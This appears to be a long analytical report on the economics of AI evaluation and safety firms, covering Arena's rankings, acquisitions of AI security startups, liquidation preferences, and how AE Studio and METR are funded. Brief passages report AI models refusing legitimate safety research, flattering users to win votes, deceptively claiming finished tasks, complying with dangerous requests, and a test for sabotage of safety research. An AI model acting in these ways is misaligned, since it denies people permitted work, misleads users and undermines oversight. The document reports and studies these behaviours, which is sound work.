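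A $1 billion sale would return all of a $100 million fund that owned 10% of the company. Faculty's sale to Accenture is therefore good evidence that a company built largely on expert labor can sometimes suit a venture fund. Accenture had a reason to pay so much, since it could offer Faculty's experts to its own clients around the world and didn't need Faculty to become a software business first. But Faculty had many kinds of customers and sold software alongside its services. A firm that tests models for a dozen developers would have less to offer such a buyer.

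AI developers could also acquire these firms. OpenAI has held early talks about buying Trail of Bits, a security firm that finds and fixes vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. The talks are evidence of interest in security experts but not of what they are worth, because The Information could not learn the size of the possible deal. OpenAI wants to build a large cybersecurity business, and hiring a whole team at once would be faster than recruiting its members separately.

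A testing firm that sold itself to OpenAI would risk losing other developers as customers, as Goodfire would have, and could no longer assess OpenAI as an outsider. OpenAI might still become safer, because its new employees would see far more than any embedded assessor, but the public would have to rely on OpenAI's account of what they found.

### What automation gains and loses

Software can find rare failures that a human team would probably miss. If an attack works once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries it 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while a program that tries it 10,000 times is almost certain to see it. The program can repeat the search after every update, at a cost that a small business could afford. Most companies that use AI agents will never hire a team like Apollo's, so without automated tests they would probably have no expert testing at all.

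All those attempts will miss a weakness that the program isn't looking for. Experts can notice something odd, ask an engineer about it and change the plan. Von Arx made a similar point about interviewing employees, who can point out what assessors have overlooked. A tool that only attacks the model would also miss risks outside it, such as monitoring that covers only some of a company's agents.

Automation also makes it easier for customers to do the work themselves. OpenAI has built GPT-Red, a red-teaming system that improves by playing against itself. Other startups, such as Haize Labs, also sell automated attacks, but AI developers have cheap computing power and complete access to their own models, so they may soon have little reason to buy this software. Outside experts would still offer a judgment that other people might believe, which developers can't produce internally.

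Expert judgment is less reliable if the experts depend on the company they are judging. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that Transluce will use to describe its working conditions at OpenAI. The standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor owns part of them, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman also argues that no such standard can remove an evaluator's need to be invited back.

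Goodfire's position at OpenAI shows that these gaps matter. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, owns shares in Goodfire, and OpenAI had discussed buying the company a few months earlier. A possible $5 billion sale is a far bigger temptation than a job offer. The harm may be limited here because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who have good reason to want accurate ones. The same ties would be much more worrying if the public relied on Goodfire to decide whether a model was safe.

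Disclosure may do less to solve this than its supporters hope. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reviewed experiments on advisers with conflicts of interest. Advisers who disclosed a conflict felt freer to give biased advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. These findings apply less directly to Apollo's right to describe the limits on its access, since those limits are not conflicts of interest and a reader who learns that Apollo saw only part of one model's training knows which conclusions to doubt.

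Selling software to many businesses can make a testing company less financially dependent on any one AI developer. A firm that earns $20 million from ten AI developers loses about a tenth of its revenue if one leaves. If the same revenue came from 1,000 businesses, the firm could publish a report that OpenAI dislikes with little financial risk. It could also test openly available models without asking permission, as METR did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. But it would still need OpenAI's permission to test a model that OpenAI has not released.

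## LMArena: model comparison that reached a billion-dollar valuation

LMArena, now called Arena, sells a different kind of evaluation from Irregular's and has grown much larger. It ranks AI models by public vote, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026. Its founders set out to learn which language models people prefer in ordinary use, not to build a safety company. AI developers turned out to be willing to pay for this information.

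### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to the site types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site then reveals which models wrote them. Counting wins would be unfair to a model that had faced strong opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of pairs. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the chance that A beats B is

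P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Suppose model A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against model B. The rating gap that fits this result is 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or about 100 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78 to 123. If B is also 100 points above model C, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. With hundreds of models, a computer looks for the ratings that best fit all the votes at once.

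Voters can like an answer for bad reasons, such as its length or its headings and lists. In 2024 the researchers added terms to the formula to estimate how much such features help an answer win and to remove this advantage from the ratings. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard based on factual accuracy as well as votes.

### From Berkeley to $3.1 billion

The project began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Contrary Research, it was an academic side project and had logged over 3 million comparisons by April 2025. That month Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica turned it into a company, LMArena. The company shortened its name in 2026, and its investor Lightspeed now lists it as "Arena (formerly LMArena)."

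| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million seed | about $600 million | none yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million Series A | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million Series B | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

LMArena raised a $150 million Series A at a post-money valuation of $1.7 billion, which its law firm confirmed in Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). That was nearly triple its first valuation, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. The company's latest round was a $200 million Series B, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

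A fund that owned 10% of Arena would hold shares worth $310 million, about three times the size of a $100 million fund but less than two thirds of a $500 million fund. That value is only on paper, because no exit has yet turned the shares into cash. The October valuation was about 31 times revenue. At the multiple of ten used in earlier examples, Arena would need $310 million in yearly revenue to be worth as much.

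The revenue may also be less steady than it looks. Customers pay for what they use instead of subscribing, as Angelopoulos acknowledged in The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Annualized revenue of $100 million means Arena earned about $8.3 million in a month. An AI developer might buy many tests in the weeks before a release and few afterward, so annualizing a month with several big releases could overstate yearly revenue.

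Investors could easily have backed the wrong company in this market. Yupp, another startup that asked the public to compare models, raised $33 million and closed in March 2026. Arena already had a large audience and a ranking that developers cited in their own announcements, advantages that a new competitor couldn't get with money alone.

### What the customers buy

Anyone can use the site and see its rankings for free. Arena's income comes from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025 that gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with the site's users. In its Series A announcement, the company wrote that AI labs need "actionable feedback on how to improve their models" and that enterprises want to know which model works best for them.

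Angelopoulos said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human ratings and other training data. This probably explains much of Arena's growth, since developers already spend heavily on such data. Mercor's annualized revenue, for example, passed $1 billion in 2026. When LMArena became a company, Bucky Moore of Lightspeed similarly described its data as something the leading labs need to improve their products.

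If a dozen developers supplied all of Arena's revenue, each would pay about $8.3 million a year, roughly four times the $2 million assumed earlier for safety evaluations. The actual figure is lower because some of the revenue comes from other businesses. But a developer can justify spending much more on information that improves its product than on a test that at best finds nothing wrong.

Arena's newer products also help customers save money. Its agent leaderboard now shows what each task costs. By Arena's own measurements, Max, which sends each request to a suitable model, performs about as well as the top models and costs 37% less.

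### The Leaderboard Illusion

Arena's customers include companies whose models it ranks. In April 2025, before Arena had sold anything to these companies, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by the AI developer Cohere, argued that the ranking already favored the largest developers.

The researchers had noticed that visitors saw Cohere's openly available model less often than its closed rivals. In a passage Willison quoted on a technology blog, they say they asked the organizers about this in November 2024 and learned that a few developers were privately testing several versions of a model. The organizers promised consistent sampling in a policy published the next month, but the researchers thought the differences continued. They then studied about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models.

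"The Leaderboard Illusion" reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) shared 29.7%. In an experiment, training a small model on more Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena questions. An AI model judged that test, so the gain with human voters could be smaller.

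Private testing can raise a rating by luck alone. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model and chance moves each rating by about 10 points. The best copy's rating will be roughly 20 points too high, equivalent to winning 53% of votes against an equal opponent. This is a small advantage in any one comparison, but it could move the model up several places where many models have similar ratings. When researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, the ratings differed by 17 points.

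LMArena replied that the study contained factual errors and a flawed simulation. It said that any developer could test models before release, and that others were not treated unfairly just because one developer chose to submit more models. It also publishes a score only for the version a developer releases. Angelopoulos answered the study again and called the public leaderboard "a charity" in a Latent Space podcast interview, *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*.

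The reply is fairly strong against the charge that developers publish their luckiest score, because new votes after the release will gradually correct a rating that was too high. It is weaker on unequal access, because a developer that tests 27 versions learns more about what voters like than one that tests a single version, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Cohere competes with the developers it criticized, so it had an interest in the outcome, but this doesn't change the counts of private tests.

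Paid evaluations make the question more important, because a developer with a large budget can now buy more detailed information about the voters who will rank its next model, even if it can't buy a higher rank. Arena has become more open since the study. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it has published its ranking code and has logged every change of method since July 2025. But it releases only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation more easily than who tested what in private. Arena has a commercial reason to keep the ranking honest, because developers would pay less for its data if nobody believed the leaderboard.

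Chasing votes may also have made some models less safe. Surge AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's pursuit of a high rank contributed to ChatGPT's excessive flattery of users in 2025. In an internal memo, Sam Altman reportedly wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena," and some staff warned that the effort could make the model unsafe. Surge sells a rival kind of human rating, so it has an interest in repeating this. At the time, OpenAI partly blamed a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings inside ChatGPT. In both accounts, the problem is that people often reward an answer for pleasing them.

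### Braintrust and the customer's own tests

Braintrust, founded by Ankur Goyal in 2023, sells evaluation tools to businesses that build products on other companies' models. A customer records what its AI product does, collects useful examples into a test set, and scores every new version before releasing it. The scores can come from ordinary code, another AI model or people. In February 2026 Braintrust announced it had raised $80 million at a valuation of $800 million.

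Suppose a bank's support assistant answers 92 of 100 test questions correctly, and a cheaper model answers 91. If switching saves the bank $200,000 a year, the savings are five times the price of a $40,000 subscription to the testing software. Braintrust would need 2,000 customers at that price to have $80 million in sales, a tenth of its valuation. That is a lot of customers, but any company with an AI product could become one.

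This business avoids Arena's conflict of interest, because customers test their own products and usually keep the results private. But the customers also decide what to test. The bank will check whether its assistant answers correctly and follows company policy. It is much less likely to pay for a test of whether the underlying model would sabotage research at an AI lab.

### What safety evaluators measure

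*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes a test for Britain's AI Security Institute of whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. The researchers found no confirmed case of sabotage. That result is useful to a government or to anyone worried about losing control of AI. A developer would find it reassuring but couldn't use it to improve a product.

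The researchers also found that two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. A commercial customer would pay to know this, because an assistant that refuses legitimate work is a worse product. The same test can therefore produce both kinds of information, and a company that depends on sales will be tempted to focus on the kind customers pay for.

Safety evaluators also compete with free results. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a free dashboard that ranks leading models on six tests for high-risk behaviors, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Few businesses would need a private version, but every business has its own documents and customers to test a general model on.

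### Arena's move toward safety

On October 8, 2026, the day of its Series B, Arena introduced an Alignment Index based on real sessions with AI agents. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the index covers unauthorized actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion." IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the round, explains that deceptive completion means falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the first ranking.

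Arena's users supply it with real conversations with AI models, which most safety evaluators lack. OpenAI notes that outsiders generally can't see such conversations, although this evidence is less likely to mislead when models behave differently under test. The research firm Sacra reports that Arena's agent service was already handling 5 million turns a month in mid-2026.

Even so, ordinary use reveals common failures much better than rare ones. Suppose a session has ten turns, and in one session in 100,000 a model makes a serious attempt to escape oversight. Arena would record five such attempts a month, out of 500,000 sessions. If 50 models shared the sessions equally, each would make one attempt about every ten months, and someone would still have to recognize it.

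On December 3 Arena published a separate ranking of how often agents carry out dangerous requests, described in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Arena selected 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models in an environment without internet access, and other AI models judged whether the agent had helped.

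The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Over five attempts at each request, MiniMax's model complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If each attempt had an independent 44.2% chance of compliance, the figure would have been about 95%, so the model must refuse some requests much more consistently than others. Agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. A company could use that difference to decide when to interrupt an agent.

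This is real safety work, though it measures misuse by people and not whether a model has hidden goals. The ranking also leaves out the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Arena plans to test them next, and it will find it harder to stay independent when it has to publish bad results about developers that may be among its largest customers.

### How far a safety founder would have to move

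A founder who sells safety evaluations already has some of the skills this market needs, such as designing tests and judging whether a difference is real. But most of the revenue would have to come from tests of usefulness, reliability or cost. A company that earned $24 million from safety evaluations, as in the Apollo example, would need another $76 million from these other tests to match Arena's $100 million.

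For a safety startup seeking a larger market, selling tests for unauthorized actions and false claims of finished work would probably be the smallest change. Businesses want to prevent both, and safety researchers worry about some of the same behavior. Apollo's monitor is already close to this market. General comparisons of writing or coding would take a founder much further from safety, and without Arena's audience the company might end up like Yupp.

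Arena's business model would also work poorly for some safety tests. Its customers pay largely to learn how to improve their models, so Arena wants them to use the results. Training on the results of a deception test carries the same risk as training on Goodfire's monitors, so a safety evaluator would have to keep some tests secret from its customers and could sell only general conclusions from them.

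A founder who mainly wants wider safety testing could also supply tests to Arena instead of competing with it. The fees might be too small to interest a venture fund, but the tests would reach an audience that took Arena three years to build.

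## Protect AI and CalypsoAI: sale prices, high valuations and who gets paid

Unlike Arena, Protect AI and CalypsoAI have already reached an exit. Both startups sold security software for AI systems, and listed companies bought them in 2025, so public filings record the prices. These sales are better evidence of what a buyer will pay for a product close to AI safety than a funding round is.

### What the buyers paid

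Former engineering leaders from Amazon and Oracle founded Protect AI in Seattle in 2022. Its software checks AI models for weaknesses, red-teams them and guards them in use. In August 2024 it raised a $60 million Series B, a year after a $35 million Series A. GeekWire cited a Bloomberg report that put its valuation at $400 million. Protect AI said it had raised $108.5 million in total.

The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI on July 22, 2025. Earlier estimates put the price at $650 million to $700 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire AI Security Firm Protect AI*. In its annual filing, Palo Alto Networks reports a price of $634.5 million, of which $607.4 million was cash and $27.1 million was share awards for work employees had already done. It issued another $79.4 million of share awards for future work, bringing the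 total commitment to about $714 million. Those additional awards are pay for staff who stay, not a return to shareholders.

CalypsoAI, founded in 2018, helped businesses find flaws in their AI systems by attacking them, and set limits on what the models could do. It had raised $43.2 million over three rounds, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 boosts AI security capabilities with acquisition of CalypsoAI* (2025). Paladin Capital Group (2025), which led its Series A and later rounds, puts the total at more than $40 million. CalypsoAI's last valuation does not seem to be public.

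F5, which sells software and equipment for running and protecting applications, bought CalypsoAI. It announced a price of $180 million in September 2025, but its later quarterly report lists $145.2 million in cash and does not explain the difference (F5, 2026). Some of the other $35 million or so may be pay for employees who stay. Accountants leave such pay out of the purchase price, as they did with most of Protect AI's share awards.

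Both buyers attributed only about a ninth of the price to technology. Palo Alto Networks assigned $70 million to Protect AI's technology and $515.8 million to goodwill, which is the part of the price not assigned to any specific asset. It attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the expected benefits of adding Protect AI's technology to its own products. F5 assigned $16.9 million to technology and $114.2 million to goodwill, and said CalypsoAI's revenue was immaterial to its own results. Neither buyer valued customer relationships separately, although Palo Alto Networks had recorded $464 million for customers it acquired from IBM the year before. The buyers apparently wanted a skilled team and a product they could sell to their existing customers.

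### What investors could have made

SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025) noted that the announced price was more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised. The investors' return was lower because founders and employees owned part of the company. If investors held half of it, their $43.2 million would have become $72.6 million at the price in F5's filing, or 1.7 times their money.

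If Protect AI's $400 million valuation included the $60 million from its Series B, the Series B investors bought 15% of the company. They would have received about $95 million from the sale, or 1.6 times their money, in less than a year. Earlier investors did better. The company had apparently raised about $13.5 million before its Series A. If the investors who provided that money bought 20% of the company and Series A investors bought another 20%, the earliest investors still had 13.6% at the sale. Their share would have been worth about $86 million, or 6.4 times their money, a little below the 7.5-times target in the survey by Gompers and colleagues.

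The table adds two other AI security companies, Robust Intelligence and Lakera, and shows what a 10% stake in each company would mean to a fund. Their sale prices are rough press estimates, and the prices in both filings above were lower than the figures that first circulated.

| Company (buyer) | Price | Value of a 10% stake | Share of a $100 million fund | Share of a $500 million fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
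| Protect AI (Palo Alto Networks) | $634.5 million | $63.5 million | 63% | 13% |
| Robust Intelligence (Cisco) | about $400 million | $40 million | 40% | 8% |
| Lakera (Check Point) | about $300 million | $30 million | 30% | 6% |
| CalypsoAI (F5) | $145.2 million | $14.5 million | 15% | 3% |

None of these sales alone would have returned even the $100 million fund. A fund that owned 10% of all four companies would have collected about $148 million. That would be a good start for a $100 million fund, but it is less than a third of what a $500 million fund needs just to pay back its investors.

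Prices like these seem normal for security startups. Palo Alto Networks' filing lists three others it bought between December 2022 and December 2023, for $198.3 million, $255.4 million and $458.6 million. These are a small sample from one buyer, and they leave out startups that grew large enough to go public. Still, a founder who builds a good security tool and sells to a larger security company should probably expect a sale price in the hundreds of millions of dollars rather than billions.

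### How a liquidation preference works

Investors usually hold preferred stock with a liquidation preference, which entitles them to a set sum before holders of common stock receive anything. Founders therefore can't calculate their share of a sale by multiplying the price by their percentage of the company.

Suppose a company sells 20% of its shares for $50 million in a Series A. It then sells 12% for $150 million in a Series B at a post-money valuation of $1.25 billion, the same as Goodfire's in February 2026. The Series B dilutes everyone else by 12%, leaving the Series A investors with 17.6% and the founders and employees, who hold common stock, with 70.4%.

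The preference is a multiple of what each investor paid. With a 1x preference, the Series A investors can claim $50 million and the Series B investors $150 million. If the company sells for $200 million, these investors receive the whole price and common shareholders get nothing.

With a non-participating preference, an investor must either take the preference or convert to common stock and share the price by percentage. The Series B investors own 12%, so they gain by converting only if the company sells for more than $1.25 billion. Below that price they keep their $150 million claim. The Series A investors own a fifth of the remaining shares, so they convert when

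20% × (sale price − $150 million) > $50 million,

which happens above $400 million.

| Sale price | Series B investors | Series A investors | Common holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $150 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $300 million | $150 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| $400 million | $150 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| $600 million | $150 million | $90 million | $360 million |
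| $1.25 billion | $150 million | $220 million | $880 million |
| $5 billion | $600 million | $880 million | $3.52 billion |

In a $600 million sale, common holders receive 60% of the price although they own 70.4% of the company. In a $300 million sale, they receive a third.

Seniority matters when the sale price is too low to cover every liquidation preference. If the company sells for $120 million and both groups rank equally, they split the money in proportion to their claims, with $90 million going to the Series B investors and $30 million to the Series A investors. If the Series B investors are senior, they receive all $120 million.

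Other terms can cost common holders much more. A participating preference gives the investor its preference plus a share of what is left, sometimes up to a cap. With an uncapped one, the Series B would collect $204 million from the $600 million sale, and common holders would get $317 million instead of $360 million. A 2x non-participating preference would give the Series B $300 million and leave common holders $240 million.

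Higher multiples tend to appear in later rounds. Broughman and Fried (2010), in *Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms*, studied 50 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 and 2004. In 46 of them the first round carried a 1x preference, but 13 of the 39 second rounds carried more than 1x. Those companies raised money around the dot-com crash, when investors could demand favorable terms, so multiples above 1x may be less common in a boom.

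Preferences usually disappear if a company goes public, because the contract then requires preferred stock to convert to common stock. If the company in the example went public at a value of $600 million, the Series B stake would be worth $72 million, less than half of what those investors would get from a sale at the same price. Common holders would have $422 million. Series B investors and common holders can therefore disagree about whether to sell the company or take it public, as well as about the price.

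### How far headline valuations overstate value

A post-money valuation treats every share as worth the same as the newest preferred share. It also counts stock options the company has set aside but not yet granted. *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) examined 135 US companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. On average, the reported valuation was 48% above the paper's estimate of fair value, and for 14 companies it was more than double.

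Gornall and Strebulaev read each company's legal filings to find out what every class of shares would receive at different exit prices. They averaged these payouts over a range of possible exit prices and dates, then solved for the company value that made the newest shares worth exactly what investors had paid. In their 2017 working paper, a company that raises $100 million on ordinary terms at a headline valuation of $1 billion has a fair value of $771 million. If the new investors get a 2x preference, the fair value falls to about $515 million. Applying the ordinary-terms discount to the company in the example above reduces its $1.25 billion valuation to roughly $960 million.

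In October 2014 the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46 each, which implied a valuation of $6 billion, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the whole company was worth $2.2 billion. The buyers would be paid before all other shareholders if the company was sold, and Square had promised them shares worth at least $18.56 each if it went public. It went public 13 months later at $9 a share, or $2.66 billion before counting the money raised in the offering, and had to give those investors an extra $93 million in shares.

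Generous terms for new investors can even hide a fall in a company's value. In August 2008, SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36% above its previous one by promising the new investors twice their money back, but by the same model, its fair value had fallen by 67%.

The estimates assume that the newest investors paid a fair price for their shares. If they overpaid, the company is worth even less. The estimates also depend on a guess about how much company values fluctuate, but the result for the ordinary case changes little over a wide range of guesses. The sample predates the AI boom, and companies that can choose among investors may not have to offer such generous terms. The basic point still holds for any company that gives its newest investors better rights than everyone else.

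Common stock is the most overvalued. Gornall and Strebulaev found that valuing it at the latest preferred price overstates its worth by 56% on average, and that 65 of the 135 companies were really worth less than $1 billion. An employee who accepts a lower salary in return for shares may be getting less than the company's reported valuation implies.

### When an offer is below the last valuation

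A company has a valuation overhang when its last valuation is above what a buyer or new investor would now pay. Suppose a buyer offers $600 million for the company in the example. If the founders hold half of the common stock, they would receive $180 million and would probably want to accept. The Series B investors would only get back the $150 million they put in. They would get the same amount from a $200 million sale, so they have little to lose by waiting.

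Now suppose that refusing the offer leads to a $3 billion sale one time in ten, and otherwise to a $200 million sale.

| | Accept $600 million | Refuse, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Series B investors | $150 million | $171 million |
| Series A investors | $90 million | $98 million |
| Common holders | $360 million | $211 million |
| Total | $600 million | $480 million |

Refusing the offer lowers the company's average value by $120 million, but both groups of investors gain because their liquidation preferences protect them if the gamble fails. Common shareholders bear the loss. Investors who control the board or hold a veto over sales can turn the offer down, and the founders must then look for a market that could support a $3 billion company.

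At $200 million the positions reverse. Investors recover all their money and may be glad to sell, while founders get nothing and have a strong reason to keep going. To get paid, founders too need a much larger outcome, so they may also decide to move into a broader market. The Trados investors, who wanted to sell when common holders stood to get very little, were in roughly the same position as the investors here.

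A high valuation can also make employees' stock options worthless. An option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, so it pays off only if the share ends up worth more than that. If the company in the example has 100 million shares, the Series B investors paid $12.50 a share. In the $600 million sale, a common share brings in about $5.11. An employee with options to buy at $6 gets nothing from them, even though the sale makes the founders rich. Many of the options Square issued around its 2014 round let employees buy at $9.11, eleven cents above its IPO price. A company in this position can issue new options at a lower price, which dilutes everyone, or try to persuade employees that a larger business will eventually make the old ones valuable.

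Accepting a lower price in the next round is painful because of anti-dilution terms, which let earlier investors convert into more shares if the company later sells stock for less than they paid. In the usual version, the price at which they convert becomes

new price = old price × (N + a) / (N + b),

where N is the number of shares before the round, a is how many shares the new money would have bought at the old price, and b is how many it actually bought. Suppose the company runs short of money and sells 12.5 million shares at $4 to raise $50 million. The Series B conversion price falls from $12.50 to $11.56, so its 12 million shares convert into about 13 million. Common holders drop from 70.4% to 62.0%, though nearly all of that comes from the cheap new shares and only about half a percentage point from the anti-dilution term.

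A harsher version, the full ratchet, lowers the conversion price to $4. The Series B would then convert into 37.5 million shares, and common holders would have 51%. Founders facing either version want to justify a price above $12.50 before the money runs out. Describing a larger market might help them justify it if sales of the original product can't.

### How often investors give up part of their claim

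Founders sometimes have enough power to make investors give common shareholders part of the sale money that the investors are owed by contract. A sale needs the board's approval, and a buyer may not want the company if its staff are angry.

In 31 of the 50 sales Broughman and Fried studied, the preferences exceeded the price, so common holders were entitled to nothing. Investors gave up part of their claim in 11 of the 50, by an average of $3.7 million, or about 11% of what they were owed under the contract. Common holders therefore received nothing for their shares in at least 20 of the 31. If investors gave up 11% in the $200 million sale above, common holders would share $22 million.

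The expected concession was about $1.5 million larger when investors lacked a majority on the board, and about $1.6 million larger for companies incorporated in California, where the law gives common holders more power than in Delaware. Investors control far fewer boards today, so founders may now have more bargaining power.

The sample is limited to completed sales in a period after a crash, and the data came from founders and executives who agreed to take part. Venuto, a co-author of a later law article, says from experience that sales often fail because investors won't renegotiate, although nobody knows how many fail this way. A count of completed sales would miss those failures and make preferences look less harmful than they are.

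A later, broader study by Broughman and Fried found that investors offered founders, executives and other common shareholders payments to support a sale in 45% of sales, averaging 9% of the deal's value. A payment that wins over the chief executive may still do nothing for an engineer with worthless options. Buyers can also pay staff directly, as Palo Alto Networks did with its $79.4 million of awards for future work. Those awards go to people the buyer wants to keep, which could leave out a former employee who spent years on the original safety research.

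### The case for raising at a high price

If the amount raised and the other terms stay the same, a higher valuation never reduces what common holders get from a sale, so none of this is a reason for founders to ask for a low one. Suppose the company had raised the same $150 million at a valuation of $500 million instead of $1.25 billion. The Series B investors would own 30%, and common holders 56%. Common holders would get $336 million from a $600 million sale, compared with $360 million at the higher valuation, and $2.8 billion from a $5 billion sale, compared with $3.52 billion.

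At the lower valuation, however, the investors would make a profit of $30 million on their $150 million from the $600 million offer, and might accept it. At the higher valuation they would make no profit. A high valuation therefore does little to reduce the founders' share of the money, but it can prevent them from selling when they want to.

The amount raised affects the payout more directly. A company that earns $24 million a year from safety evaluations, as in the Apollo example, might sell for $240 million at ten times revenue. Common holders would receive $190 million if only the Series A preference had to be paid first, but $40 million if both rounds' preferences did. This comparison assumes that the company spent the extra $150 million without becoming more valuable. If $100 million were still in the bank, a buyer would pay for that too, and common holders would get most of it. Protect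 AI still had $50.5 million in cash when it was sold.

More money also gives a team more time, which can matter more for safety research than for most products. If each of 50 researchers costs $300,000 a year, $150 million would support them for ten years and $50 million for a little over three, though heavy use of computing would shorten both periods considerably. A team that doesn't need to raise money soon can work on problems with no immediate customer and refuse contracts that would distract from them.

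A large round also helps with hiring. A safety startup with a small seed round can't compete for researchers for long against AI developers that can offer very high pay. A high valuation may reassure candidates that the company will survive. Early employees benefit most, since they usually have options at a low price. Those who join just after the round carry more of the risk that the valuation was too high.

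These advantages depend on founders being able to spend slowly. Investors who paid $1.25 billion want the company to be worth several times that, which won't happen if the money sits in a bank while 50 people do research. A founder who wants ten years of research would need to agree on that plan with investors before the round, and ideally on a price above which they could not veto a sale.

A lower valuation made Protect AI's decision easier. At a $400 million valuation, even its newest investors could profit from a $634.5 million sale. If they had invested $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, on the terms in the example, the same offer would only have returned their money.

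## AE Studio and METR: safety work paid for without venture capital

Founders need a large exit mainly because they have sold shares to investors who expect one. AE Studio, a Los Angeles consultancy, has no outside investors and pays for alignment research partly from its profits. METR, a nonprofit and one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, relies on donations. Both avoid the pressure to become very large, but clients, donors and AI developers influence them in other ways.

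### A consultancy with a research team

AE Studio has funded its own growth since 2016 and employs 150 to 160 people. Its clients buy fairly ordinary AI work. AE Studio runs at least eight machine-learning models a day for an airline's pricing, network and marketing, and has built software that turns messy invoices into structured data.

AE Studio first used money from consulting and its own startups to fund work on brain-computer interfaces, devices that let people control machines with brain signals, according to its *AE and AI Alignment*. It later funded alignment research the same way. AE Studio tells job applicants that it sold one of its in-house startups "for millions of dollars," so an exit can help pay for research here too, but the company doesn't need one to survive.

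AE Studio looks for alignment ideas that other groups neglect, and accepts that each may have only a small chance of mattering. A venture fund also backs many ventures that are unlikely to succeed, but AE Studio's ideas don't have to become companies. One of these ideas is gradient routing, a training method that confines certain knowledge to a chosen part of a neural network so developers can switch that part off. Another, self-other overlap, trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways internally, to try to make it deceive people less. In a 2024 experiment by the company's researchers, this cut one small model's deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.2%. The test used a simple invented scenario about a burglar, so it is weak evidence about how a more capable model would behave.

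AE Studio doesn't publish its revenue or its research budget. If 130 consultants each brought in $250,000 a year and the company kept 10% as profit, the resulting $3.25 million would pay for about 11 researchers at $300,000 each. To add ten more researchers, the company would need another $30 million in sales and 120 more consultants. Research funded this way can grow only as fast as the consultancy, and a bad year for clients could wipe out the research budget.

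Profits don't cover all of the research, however. AE Studio founded a nonprofit, the AI Alignment Foundation, whose funders include the UK's AI Security Institute, the Amaranth Foundation and Anthropic. AE Studio's job posting *Alignment Scientist/Engineer* describes the research as supported by the consultancy and channeled through the foundation. This solves a problem Conjecture had, because donors can give to a charity without also benefiting a company's shareholders. But it makes AE Studio harder to use as an example, because outsiders can't tell how much the profits contribute. In another job posting, *Alignment Research Manager*, the company says it uses its profits to fund research, while its website calls the research team "independent and grant-funded," and both can be true.

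Clients probably have little influence over what the researchers study, since an airline has no reason to care about self-other overlap. They have more influence over who does the research, because when a large client needs help, a good engineer brings in more money on that project than in the lab. AE Studio's owners could also end the research at any time, and they don't appear to have made any public commitment that would prevent this.

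### METR's income and its rule on payment

METR had revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Donations made up 99.7% of the revenue, and interest on savings made up the rest. The $5.4 million surplus would have paid for about eight more months of spending at the same rate.

Much of METR's early money came through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund a few big projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's share at about $17 million. Later donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Geoff Ralston, whose venture fund invested in Apollo Research, has also donated. METR now lists about 25 technical staff besides its leaders.

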